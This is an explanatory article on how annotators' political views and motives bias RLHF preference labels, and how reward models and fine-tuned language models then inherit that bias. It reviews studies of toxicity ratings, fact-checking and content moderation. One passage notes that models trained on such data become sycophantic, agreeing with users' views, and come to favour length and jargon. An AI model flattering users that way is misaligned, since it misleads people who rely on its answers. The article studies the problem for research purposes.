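# Diagnosing motivated judgments in human feedback data for AI training

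## What a motivated label is and how it reaches a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a language model's outputs, and the developer trains the model towards the outputs they favoured. A person who compares, rates or classifies outputs is an annotator, and each recorded judgment is a label. RLHF works as intended only if labels reflect what annotators were asked to judge. A motivated label fails to do this, at least in part, because what the annotator wants to be true, or wants to happen, has moved it beyond what the evidence and the task rules support. Most research on such judgments comes from psychology and surveys, and how far it applies to AI training is an open question.

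*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two answers about the death penalty from a study in which the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models. The answer from an Alibaba model favored abolition because an execution leaves no second chance, and it mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. The answer from a Google model, which had been instructed to stay neutral, gave strong arguments for each side and included the fact that American states remain divided. Suppose an annotator who opposes the death penalty picks the Alibaba answer as the better one, and an annotator who supports it picks the Google answer. The developer receives two opposite labels without the reasons for either.

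Those two annotators are invented, but people's politics do affect how they see such answers. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a study of over 10,000 Americans, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as slanted towards Democratic views, and Republicans saw a stronger slant. This measures perceived slant rather than preference, and people can prefer an answer they think is slanted. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, come closer to a preference label. They asked 7,434 people for their positions on disputed policies and then for their approval of AI answers on the same issues. On average, approval was less than 10 per cent lower for a balanced answer than for one that took the participant's side. So taking a person's side gains some approval,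 though perhaps less than one would expect. Ratings of an answer's fairness, bias and quality as a summary were also closely correlated with approval. People may call fair whatever they like, or good answers may simply tend to be fair.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the path from label to model into four steps. First, annotators rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. The developer then combines the rankings where several people have judged the same output. Next, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, which scores any output. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often.

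Annotators often use a five- or eight-point scale to mark how strongly they prefer one answer over another. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before they train the reward model, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, also known as the Boltzmann choice model:

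P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here P is the probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B. The rewards r_A and r_B represent how good each answer is, on the scale that the reward model has to learn. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and gives 0.5 when the two rewards are equal. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices track the difference in reward. At β = 0 the annotator picks either answer with equal probability. If A is better by 1, the annotator picks it 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 95 per cent of the time at β = 3. Comparisons alone determine only the product of β and the reward difference, so developers commonly fix β at 1 for everyone and let the learned rewards set the scale, but a method can also give each annotator a separate β.

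Training the reward model uses this formula to infer rewards from annotators' choices. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting rewards differ by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The fit uses only the choices, so a label given out of loyalty to a side has the same weight as one based on a careful reading.

In the last step, training shifts the language model towards answers with high reward, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is small, small differences in reward produce large differences in behaviour. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, using methods such as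 direct preference optimization, but the labels still determine which answers the model moves towards.

For mathematics and code, developers can often replace human preferences with rewards from ground-truth answers, unit tests and formal checkers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) points out that this approach is hard to extend to open-ended tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, keeps an RLHF stage for open-ended quality, "where no deterministic verifier exists". Disputed policy questions are open-ended in this sense, since no checker can establish which of the two death-penalty answers is better.

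A developer who reuses an existing reward model also inherits any bias in the labels behind it. The *Rufus-Air* team, for example, collected no new labels and took its rewards from an existing open reward model. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers which found that most of their methodology sections gave no statistics on agreement between annotators, so outside readers have little chance of spotting such a bias. The same paper lists safety classifiers, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as other uses of human judgments, so motivated labels can affect more than preference training.

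### Five sources of a gap between annotators

The two annotators in the death-penalty case may have chosen differently for at least five reasons, two of which don't involve a motive.

They may know different things. Someone who has read the research on deterrence may catch a false statistic that another annotator takes on trust. Their beliefs about the model also matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) proposed in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that annotators judge behaviour partly by what they expect this particular agent to do in the same situation and afterwards. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. An annotator who believes the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If training on that preference yields a car that steers imperfectly, it may go over the edge, and the annotator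 has made an honest mistake. Their version of the choice formula replaces the best possible conduct with the conduct the annotator expects of the agent.

They tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. Participants saw the car drive well, saw it drift across lanes and crash, or saw no video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster manoeuvre and a more cautious one. Participants who had watched the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This is the chance that a random member of the crash group was more cautious than a random member of the good-driving group, minus the chance of the reverse. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis kept only answers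 that participants gave with extremely high confidence, after quality checks had removed 113 of the original 259 people. Still, the result concerns preference labels for training an agent, though for driving clips rather than text. The video changed what people believed about the car, and their labels shifted even though no group had anything to gain from either choice.

Mistaken beliefs of this kind can make the trained agent perform worse. Dandekar and colleagues used labels from a simulated labeller to train an agent with no action noise in a simulated grid with cliffs. When the labeller wrongly assumed that the agent had 50 per cent random action noise, the agent's average return fell from 7.92 to 3.47. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels they tried.

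Annotators may also agree on every fact but weigh values differently. Hall, in Harrison's account, gives the death penalty as an example, where one person puts the risk of executing an innocent man first and another puts justice for the victim first. Vague instructions leave more room for such differences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. These annotators disagree about what they are being asked, and better instructions might remove the disagreement. Whether a real difference in values counts as a fault depends on why the developer hired annotators. In Coyne's terms, annotators who extend the developer's judgment should leave their values out of the label, while those who act with some authority on behalf of the public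 are there to bring their values in.

A motivated belief is sincerely held but shaped by a wish to hold it. The annotator who opposes the death penalty might read the Google answer's paragraph on deterrence with unusual suspicion, find a weakness, and honestly mark the answer down as inaccurate. Psychologists call this process motivated reasoning. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes it as a contest between accuracy goals, the desire to be correct, and directional goals, the desire to reach a certain conclusion. People tend to accept welcome information quickly and to examine unwelcome information until they find grounds to dismiss it. They also want to feel objective and need some justification for their conclusions, which limits the effect. It is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in many comparisons between two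 competent answers. None of this research used AI feedback data.

In an expressive response, the annotator gives an answer they do not fully believe. For example, they may see that the Alibaba reply leaves out half the argument and still choose it to show support for abolition.

A strategic response is meant to bring about an effect. An annotator might think the Google answer is better but vote for the Alibaba one, expecting the labels to train a chatbot that millions of people consult. Whether such a label counts as motivated depends on the instructions. Coyne gives the example of asking annotators whether the system should be able to produce a given output. An annotator who considers consequences when answering that question is following the instructions. If annotators are instead asked "which reply is more accurate?", an answer based on consequences is a motivated label.

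### The label as a sum

A simple sum helps to keep these sources apart:

label = quality of the item + prior knowledge + values + motive × stake + noise

In a comparison, positive numbers favour answer A and negative numbers favour answer B. The quality term is the real difference between the two answers by the task's standard, and it is the same for every annotator. Prior knowledge and values are what the annotator brings to the item. The stake is what the annotator or their group gains or loses from the label, whether that is the comfort of a welcome conclusion, a show of support or a change in the chatbot. The motive is how strongly the annotator responds to that stake. Motive and stake are multiplied because a partisan with nothing at stake and an indifferent person with much at stake should both give an undistorted label. Noise covers slips, fatigue and passing mood. If the noise follows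 a logistic distribution, the probability that the sum is positive is σ applied to the sum of the other terms, which is again the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1.

A developer who sees only the choices cannot tell a difference in values from a difference in motive, however many labels there are. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A is the Alibaba answer and the Google answer is better by 0.5, so quality is −0.5. Suppose also that motive × stake is +1 for the opponent of the death penalty and −1 for the supporter, and that knowledge and values are zero. The opponent then picks the Alibaba answer 62 per cent of the time and the supporter 18 per cent. If the motive is zero instead and the values term is +1 for the opponent and −1 for the supporter, the probabilities are the same.

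Psychologists call a closely related difficulty the observational equivalence problem. What partisans want to be true is usually also what they already believe, so a biased judgment may come from either. Hutmacher and colleagues describe how Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the two by measuring participants' prior beliefs about a policy and their support for it before asking them to judge the quality of a fictitious study. Some participants knew the study's results and others did not. Beliefs and desires both contributed to the bias. But the two can never be separated completely. A person who has long wanted executions to deter crime may have spent years reading whatever supported that view, and by the time that person labels anything, an old motive has become part of the knowledge term. The sum is useful for designing tests, but it should not be taken as a theory of the mind.

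### Why noise averages out and a shared motive does not

The average of many labels on an item is the item's quality plus the averages of the other terms. The spread of independent, zero-mean noise in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so with 10,000 labels it is a hundredth of what it is in a single label. The average of motive × stake does not shrink as labels are added. If most annotators lean the same way, more labels give a more precise estimate of the item's quality plus their shared bias, not of its quality alone.

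Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out how stress among annotators affects a reward model, and the same algebra applies to any shift in one direction, including one caused by motive. If a fraction f of the labels come from annotators whose probability of choosing A has risen by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split evenly splits 53 to 47 in favour of A, and the reward model learns a difference of about 0.12 where there should be none. Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.12/λ), which raises them by 13 per cent at λ = 1 and more than triples them at λ = 0.1. These values are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in a working system.

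Correlation between annotators is a separate problem from the shift of f × δ, which remains even if every annotator works independently. Correlation reduces the amount of information in the data. For 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. A developer who treated them as 1,000 independent labels would be far too confident in the result.

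Labelers' opposite motives can cancel out. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty are equally numerous and equally partisan, the average label barely shifts, and the reward model may learn something close to the true difference in quality. This depends on the makeup of the workforce, and large developers often hire through a few vendors whose staff may come from the same region. There is no particular reason to expect such a pool to be balanced on any given dispute.

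Experiments on AI preference data offer limited support for this account. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that randomising a quarter of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, only from 0.843 to 0.804. This randomisation pulls every preference towards an even split without reversing it, so a true 70 per cent becomes 65. Directional patterns can instead give a model preferences that people do not share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that stylistic features such as length, structure and jargon correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences and at −0.12 with people's. The models probably learned this preference from regularities in the training comparisons. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, is more closely related to motive. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing human preference data in which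 answers that matched a user's views were more likely to win. Some apparent noise may not be random either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was directional.

### What each of the four tests changes

Labels alone cannot identify the motive term, so a developer has to change the item, the annotator or the incentives and see whether the labels change too. An identity contrast gives the same item to different annotators, as when researchers compare toxicity ratings from people of different backgrounds. This holds the item's quality fixed but changes knowledge, values and motive all at once. A neutral control item keeps the same annotators but gives them an item of the same form and difficulty on which neither side has anything to gain. An accuracy incentive pays annotators for answers that match a standard of correctness, which weakens the motive relative to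 the wish to be right. Varying the outcome stake changes only what the annotator stands to gain or lose from the label, for the same item and annotator.

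## Comparing annotators who differ in identity or opinion

An identity contrast is the simplest of the four tests because it needs only some information about the annotators, not special items or payments. Much of the early evidence comes from content labelling, where annotators judge posts by members of the public rather than answers from a model.

### Toxicity ratings and the annotator's attitudes

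Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 online posts. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and used a screening survey to get a mix of races and political views. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, for example "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and contained no swearing or prejudice. The other five, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords but insulted no group. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes, including racist beliefs (denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities).

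The correlations between attitudes and ratings changed direction with the type of post:

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts, rated racist | AAE posts, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.574 | +0.089 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.441 | +0.076 (borderline) | +0.171 |
| Traditionalism | −0.237 | not significant | +0.252 |
| Belief in one correct English | −0.167 | not significant | +0.106 |

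Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Ratings of anti-Black posts shared about 33 per cent of their variation with annotators' racist beliefs and 19 per cent with their politics, which is a lot for a single trait. Race mattered much less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly on whether the posts were racist. A developer who balanced this pool by race alone would have missed most of the disagreement.

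Conservatives rated swearing as more offensive than liberals did, so leniency cannot be the whole explanation for their ratings, because lenient raters would have given lower scores to everything. This reasoning is a rough version of difference-in-differences, which compares the gap between groups on one type of item with the gap on another. The AAE correlations from these 15 posts are too small to be strong evidence, since +0.089 corresponds to less than 1 per cent of the variation.

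A second experiment gives better evidence on AAE. Sap and colleagues had 173 annotators rate 571 posts from existing toxicity datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. The analysis allowed for each annotator's general tendency to rate high or low. Conservatives again rated AAE posts as more offensive (a coefficient of 0.143) and more racist (0.206), and the difference was larger for posts with a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed (0.465 for racism). Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower racism ratings (−0.185), but political leaning was not a significant predictor for those posts. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, white and Black annotators did not differ in their ratings of AAE.

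The instructions matter when judging whether these labels are motivated. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for people's own perceptions and gave no definition of toxicity, so a conservative and a liberal who disagree about a post have both done the task correctly. Whether a developer should keep such differences is a separate question from what causes them. The same gap would mean something else if annotators had received a strict definition and still split along political lines.

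Sap and colleagues also tested whether such differences show up in a deployed system, by comparing different groups' ratings of the 571 posts with toxicity scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators low in them, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with women's ratings than with men's (a difference of 0.22) and more strongly with traditionalists' ratings than with other annotators' (0.10). Sap and colleagues call this a pilot study and interpret it as a sign that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts. That interpretation goes somewhat too far, because a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and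 fall together and is little evidence of whether one set is too low. The correlations also don't establish that people with these attitudes labelled the data used to build Perspective.

### Ratings of language-model answers

Similar differences appear in human feedback on AI answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read five answers that an uncensored language model had given to prompts about gender, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. The participants received definitions of all five terms, so they had more guidance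 than the annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes*.

The researchers estimated the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed. Men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic and 20.9 per cent less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9 per cent more sensitive and 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants rated them 58 per cent more sensitive and 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages probably refer to the odds of giving a higher rating, which this kind of statistical model estimates, so they look larger than the shifts on the five-point scale would. Politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotypical bias or helpfulness, so a developer who looks for a partisan gap on only one dimension could easily miss it.

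These gaps carried over into trained models. Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimization to fine-tune seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' (p = 0.010), and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's (p = 0.002). The emotional awareness result is a little surprising, since conservatives had found the original answers more emotionally aware than liberals had. One possible reason is that generous ratings leave less contrast between good and bad answers for the training to use.

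Annotators within each group also disagreed a great deal. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An annotator's politics therefore only weakly predicts their label, and a developer who corrected every conservative's ratings by the average gap between the groups would miscorrect many of those ratings.

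At least some of the disagreement was useful for training. When Ali and colleagues trained on every rating, toxicity fell by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when they first reduced each answer's ratings to a majority vote. The larger number of labels doesn't seem to be the main reason, because averaging each answer's ratings into one label did nearly as well (0.229). These results don't show why people disagreed, though. Ali and colleagues told all participants that their ratings would help to train future language models, which gave participants some reason to answer strategically. Since everyone received the same notice, comparing the groups cannot show whether anyone did.

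Developers can make such comparisons only if their annotators differ. If nearly everyone in a pool leans the same way, comparing identity groups may show no gap even though the labels share a strong bias. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known alignment datasets, Anthropic-HH and DICES, as relying on demographically narrow pools. The paper's own ratings varied little with demographics, but they came from language models, so they are not evidence that human annotators agree.

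### Asking for an opinion on the topic

Group membership only roughly predicts which label a person wants an item to get. Many conservatives, for example, oppose the death penalty. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, 2018) proposed the more direct approach of asking annotators what they think about the topic.

Annotators label sentences as "biased", "neutral" or "I don't know", and receive a guideline and several examples of biased and neutral sentences. The sentences come from Wikipedia and ideological books and cover ten controversies, including abortion, capital punishment and feminism. Each controversy has a main statement, such as "Abortion should be legal", two opinionated sentences that support it and two that oppose it. After labelling the opinionated sentences, annotators rate how strongly they agree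 with each main statement on a five-point scale.

Hube and colleagues predicted that people would more often call a sentence neutral if they agreed with it. Someone who wants abortion to be illegal might see a sentence that calls it murder as a plain description. The labeling rules concern wording, so a person's view of abortion should not affect the label. A gap between annotators with opposing views is therefore more troubling here than in a task where annotators report personal perceptions. Having sentences on both sides of every controversy also helps distinguish strict annotators, who call everything biased, from those who call only the opposing side's sentences biased.

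Hube and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Yano, Resnik and Smith asked people to mark political bias in sentences. Conservatives saw more bias than moderates did in sentences from both ends of the political spectrum. If the study had used sentences from only one side, a researcher could have mistaken this general strictness for partisanship.

The 2018 paper sets out a method and a prediction. Hube and colleagues followed it with *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019). According to *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues, 2023), the 2019 study found that making annotators aware that they might be biased reduced the bias, as did having them think about the answers other annotators might give. The second approach is related to paying people for predicting others'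 labels.

If a reminder shrinks the gap, missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the reminder adds no facts about abortion. Some annotators must have been able to apply the rules more evenly than they had. But the reminder may also lead people to overcorrect or to give the answer they think the researcher wants, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the new labels are more accurate.

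Hube and colleagues also considered giving less weight to strongly biased annotators, or balancing labels from people with different opinions. Balancing would let opposite motives cancel out, but it requires knowing each person's view on every topic. Giving an annotator less weight is riskier, because someone whose labels follow their opinions may have a motive or may know the subject better than the others.

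When experts have established the right answer, researchers can see which group is wrong as well as how far apart the groups are. *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed judgments from 200 American crowd workers on 180 political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The workers overestimated truthfulness by an average of 0.32, where the largest possible error was 2. Very conservative and Republican workers overestimated it more than others. Workers, especially Republicans, also had a slight tendency to be most generous to statements that fitted their own politics.

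Because workers generally rated statements as truer than they were, their extra suspicion of the other party's statements made those judgments more accurate. A motivated label can thus be more accurate than an unmotivated one, and a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the motive. The analysis was exploratory, and Draws and colleagues could not tell whether workers were generous because they liked the speaker or because they liked the message. In a follow-up study designed to test hypotheses from the first, they found that workers' belief in science also affected their judgments. That effect may have more to do with which sources people trust than with what they want to be true. All of these judgments concern statements by politicians, but the task closely resembles checking the factual claims in a model's answer.

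### How honest annotators come to disagree

None of these gaps is enough to establish a motive, since the groups also differ in knowledge and values. A small calculation shows how large a gap prior beliefs alone can produce. Suppose two annotators have to judge the reliability of a study which reports that executions deter murder. Before seeing the result, both think the study has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. They also agree that a reliable study gets the right answer 90 per cent of the time and that an unreliable one reports deterrence half the time whatever the truth. Their only difference is that one puts the chance that executions deter murder at 80 per cent and the other puts it at 20 per cent.

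For the annotator who expects deterrence, a reliable study would report it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. By Bayes' rule, the study then has a 0.74/(0.74 + 0.50), or about 60 per cent, chance of being reliable. For the other annotator, a reliable study would report deterrence with probability 0.26, and the chance that it is reliable is about 34 per cent. They therefore give opposite labels when asked whether the study is more likely reliable than not. Both have reasoned correctly, and they would disagree even if neither cared whether there is a deterrent effect.

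Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the standard experiments in this field often undermine causal inference. The problem is easy to overlook because the experiments use random assignment. A researcher might toss a coin to decide whether a participant reads a study that favours their party or one that favours the other. But the toss doesn't affect what the participant already believed. People usually expect the results they welcome, so the toss changes both whether the result is welcome and whether it is expected. If participants rate the welcome study as better, they may have favoured their party or reasoned like the two annotators above. The notes to *How does your identity influence what you believe*, a podcast episode with Tappin, describe the rival explanation as "just due to plain old boring prior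 beliefs".

Researchers can measure those beliefs and adjust for them, as Celniker and Ditto did in their work on policy beliefs and desires, but this helps only to the extent that the measurement is good. If a questionnaire captures half of what a person believes about deterrence, party membership will still correlate with some of the rest, and the adjusted gap will still partly reflect a difference in knowledge. Differences in values raise the same difficulty.

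Better designs vary something other than the identity or opinions that annotators already have. They can change the group a text mentions, state the facts for every annotator, or create new groups for the study.

### Changing only the group in the text

A counterfactual query is a pair of texts that are identical except for the group they name. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) lists such queries as a direction for future work on measuring the social biases of crowd workers. For AI feedback, the pair could show a model declining, in the same words, to write a joke about Republican senators in one text and Democratic senators in the other. Annotators would rate how reasonable the refusal was.

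An annotator who thinks models refuse too often should mark down both versions of the refusal, and one who dislikes jokes about politicians should approve of both. If Republicans accept the refusal mainly when it protects Republicans, and Democrats mainly when it protects Democrats, neither a general dislike of refusals nor the quality of the wording can explain the pattern. This method compares ratings within each group, so the groups no longer need to have the same overall standard.

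Showing both versions to the same person lets researchers measure each individual, but many people will notice the pair and try to look consistent. Giving each version to a random half of each group avoids this problem, though researchers can then measure only group averages.

Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, used a related method, a conjoint experiment, with 2,564 respondents. Conjoint experiments vary the features of the cases respondents judge, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. The cases were social media posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination. Respondents decided whether to remove the post and whether to punish the account. They were more willing to act if the post's consequences were severe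 or the user had offended before. The account holder's party had little or no effect, but Democratic and Republican respondents still differed on removal.

So a partisan gap can exist even when a party label has little influence. But a small average effect of the label doesn't rule out partisan motivation. If Democrats go easy on Democratic accounts and Republicans on Republican ones, the effects can cancel in the average, so it is more useful to check whether the two groups react to the label in opposite directions. The content of a post can also matter to a party, regardless of the label on the account. For example, a post that denies an election result may help one party whoever wrote it.

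Swapping a name can also change what a text means. The claim that a party's senators voted for a bill may be true of one party and false of the other, and an honest annotator should then give different labels. The same insult may do more harm to one group than to another, so a toxicity guideline based on harm may justify different ratings. The reclaimed slur in the work by Sap and colleagues means different things depending on who uses it. Counterfactual queries work best when the annotation rules clearly require the same label for both versions. Even then, a difference in labels shows that annotators respond to the group, but they may be acting on a sincere belief about it rather than a wish to help or hurt it.

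### Fixing the facts in a dispute over removal

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) uses one experiment to try to measure three explanations for disagreement about removing misinformation. The "fact gap" is disagreement about what is false. "Party promotion" is the wish to leave false content online because it helps one's own party. The "preference gap" is a difference in how willing people are to remove false content, whichever party it helps. In the terms of the sum, party promotion is motive × stake, the preference gap is mostly a difference in values, and the fact gap may include both honest knowledge and motivated belief.

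The participants were 1,120 Democrats and Republicans from a national survey panel in the summer of 2021. Each saw two false headlines in random order, one that suited their own party and one that suited the other. The headlines came from a set of 18 that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated false and that had been pretested for political slant. One pro-Republican headline claimed that President Biden had broken his own mask mandate within hours of signing it. Participants read that fact-checkers had found each headline false, which was meant to remove the fact gap. They then said whether the platform should remove the headline, whether removal would be censorship, and whether they would report the headline as harmful.

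The analysis used the equation

Y = β_D(D × H_D) + β_R(R × H_R) + γ_D D + γ_R R + ε

Y is 1 if the participant wants the headline removed and 0 otherwise. D is 1 for a Democrat, and R is 1 for a Republican. H_D is 1 if the headline suits Democrats, and H_R is 1 if it suits Republicans. γ_D is the rate at which Democrats want to remove headlines that do not suit them, and β_D is the change in that rate when a headline suits them. The difference γ_D − γ_R measures the preference gap, and the two β coefficients measure party promotion. ε covers everything else.

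| Response | Democrats, all headlines | Republicans, all headlines | Preference gap, unwelcome headlines | Change when the headline suits one's party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 | Democrats −0.11, Republicans none |
| Report it as harmful | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.30 | Democrats −0.13, Republicans none |
| Call removal censorship | 0.29 | 0.65 | −0.37 | none in either party |

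Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to want headlines removed, but most of that gap remained whichever party the headline favoured. On pro-Republican headlines, 75 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans wanted removal, a gap of 41 points. On pro-Democratic headlines, the figures were 64 and 34 per cent, a gap of 30 points. Only the 11-point difference between these gaps looks like the effect of a motive to help a party, and it came entirely from Democrats. An ordinary identity contrast would have shown only the overall gap, which readers might naturally have blamed on partisanship.

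Despite the statement about fact-checkers, participants rated 20.32 per cent of the headlines as somewhat or very accurate, and they did so more often for headlines they liked. Democrats rated 25 per cent of pro-Democratic headlines as accurate and 11 per cent of pro-Republican ones. Republicans rated 32 per cent of pro-Republican headlines as accurate and 21 per cent of pro-Democratic ones.

Appel and colleagues dealt with this in several ways. When they kept only the answers of people who agreed that a headline was inaccurate, the preference gap stayed the same and party promotion among Democrats shrank slightly. But Democrats and Republicans who accept a fact-check may differ in ways the survey did not measure. They also found the same pattern for eight headlines that both parties considered inaccurate to a similar degree. Finally, they estimated how much of the change among Democrats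 was mediated by beliefs about accuracy. Those beliefs accounted for 62 per cent of the drop for removal (0.065 of 0.103) and 32 per cent of the change for reporting a headline as harmful. This calculation assumes that no unmeasured trait affects both what people believe and what they want removed, although the conclusion held under fairly large departures from that assumption.

The 62 per cent may partly reflect motive. A Democrat may have judged a headline accurate because it was pleasant to believe. If so, adjusting for perceived accuracy removes this motivated belief from the estimate and leaves mainly deliberate or expressive favouritism, so the remaining 0.039 could well understate the total effect of motive. Whether this matters depends on what a developer wants to fix, since evidence might change a sincere belief but have little effect on a strategic answer.

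The cause of the preference gap is also unknown. It could come from deep moral values or from positions that people pick up from party leaders. Appel and colleagues point out that a study fifteen years earlier had found Democrats more protective of free speech than Republicans, which perhaps suggests that the gap can change. Nobody paid participants for honest answers, so some may have answered to show support for their side. The participants were also members of the public judging headlines. Trained annotators with detailed rules might show a smaller preference gap, because the rules would settle some questions that the survey left to each person's judgment.

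### Assigning people to teams at random

Real partisans have a history with their side, so Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) created new sides. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they recruited over 600 Americans online and gave them a sham personality test that supposedly showed whether they belonged to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. The researchers had actually assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged whether statements were true or false. Some statements were flattering to Spain, such as the claim that it had produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others were flattering to Greece.

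Because people were assigned to teams at random, members of Team Spain and Team Greece had the same values and knew the same amount about Spain on average. A systematic difference between the teams must therefore come from the assignment. This avoids the main objection to comparing Democrats with Republicans, which is that they may also differ in knowledge and values.

The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true statements from false ones from how readily they accept statements in general. In the standard version, H is the share of true statements that a person accepts and F is the share of false statements that they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, and then

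sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½(z(H) + z(F))

In an invented example, members of Team Spain accept 70 per cent of true and 40 per cent of false statements that flatter Spain, but 60 per cent of true and 30 per cent of false statements that flatter Greece. Their sensitivity is 0.78 in both cases, so they are equally good at telling true from false. Their threshold is −0.14 for statements that flatter Spain and +0.14 for statements that flatter Greece, so they demand less evidence for a claim they welcome.

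Hubeny and colleagues found this kind of shift. People were more accepting of statements that favoured their randomly assigned team and less accepting of those that favoured the other. The Association for Psychological Science gives no figure for the size of the shift, but the result shows that a partisan gap can arise without differences in prior knowledge.

The same measures could be useful in AI feedback wherever annotators mark factual claims in a model's answer as true or false. A group that lacks knowledge about a topic should have low sensitivity, and a group that favours one side should have different thresholds for claims that help and hurt it. But among real partisans, a shifted threshold does not prove motive, because an honest person who expects a claim to be true should also need less evidence to accept it. Hubeny and colleagues can rule out this explanation because they used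 random assignment.

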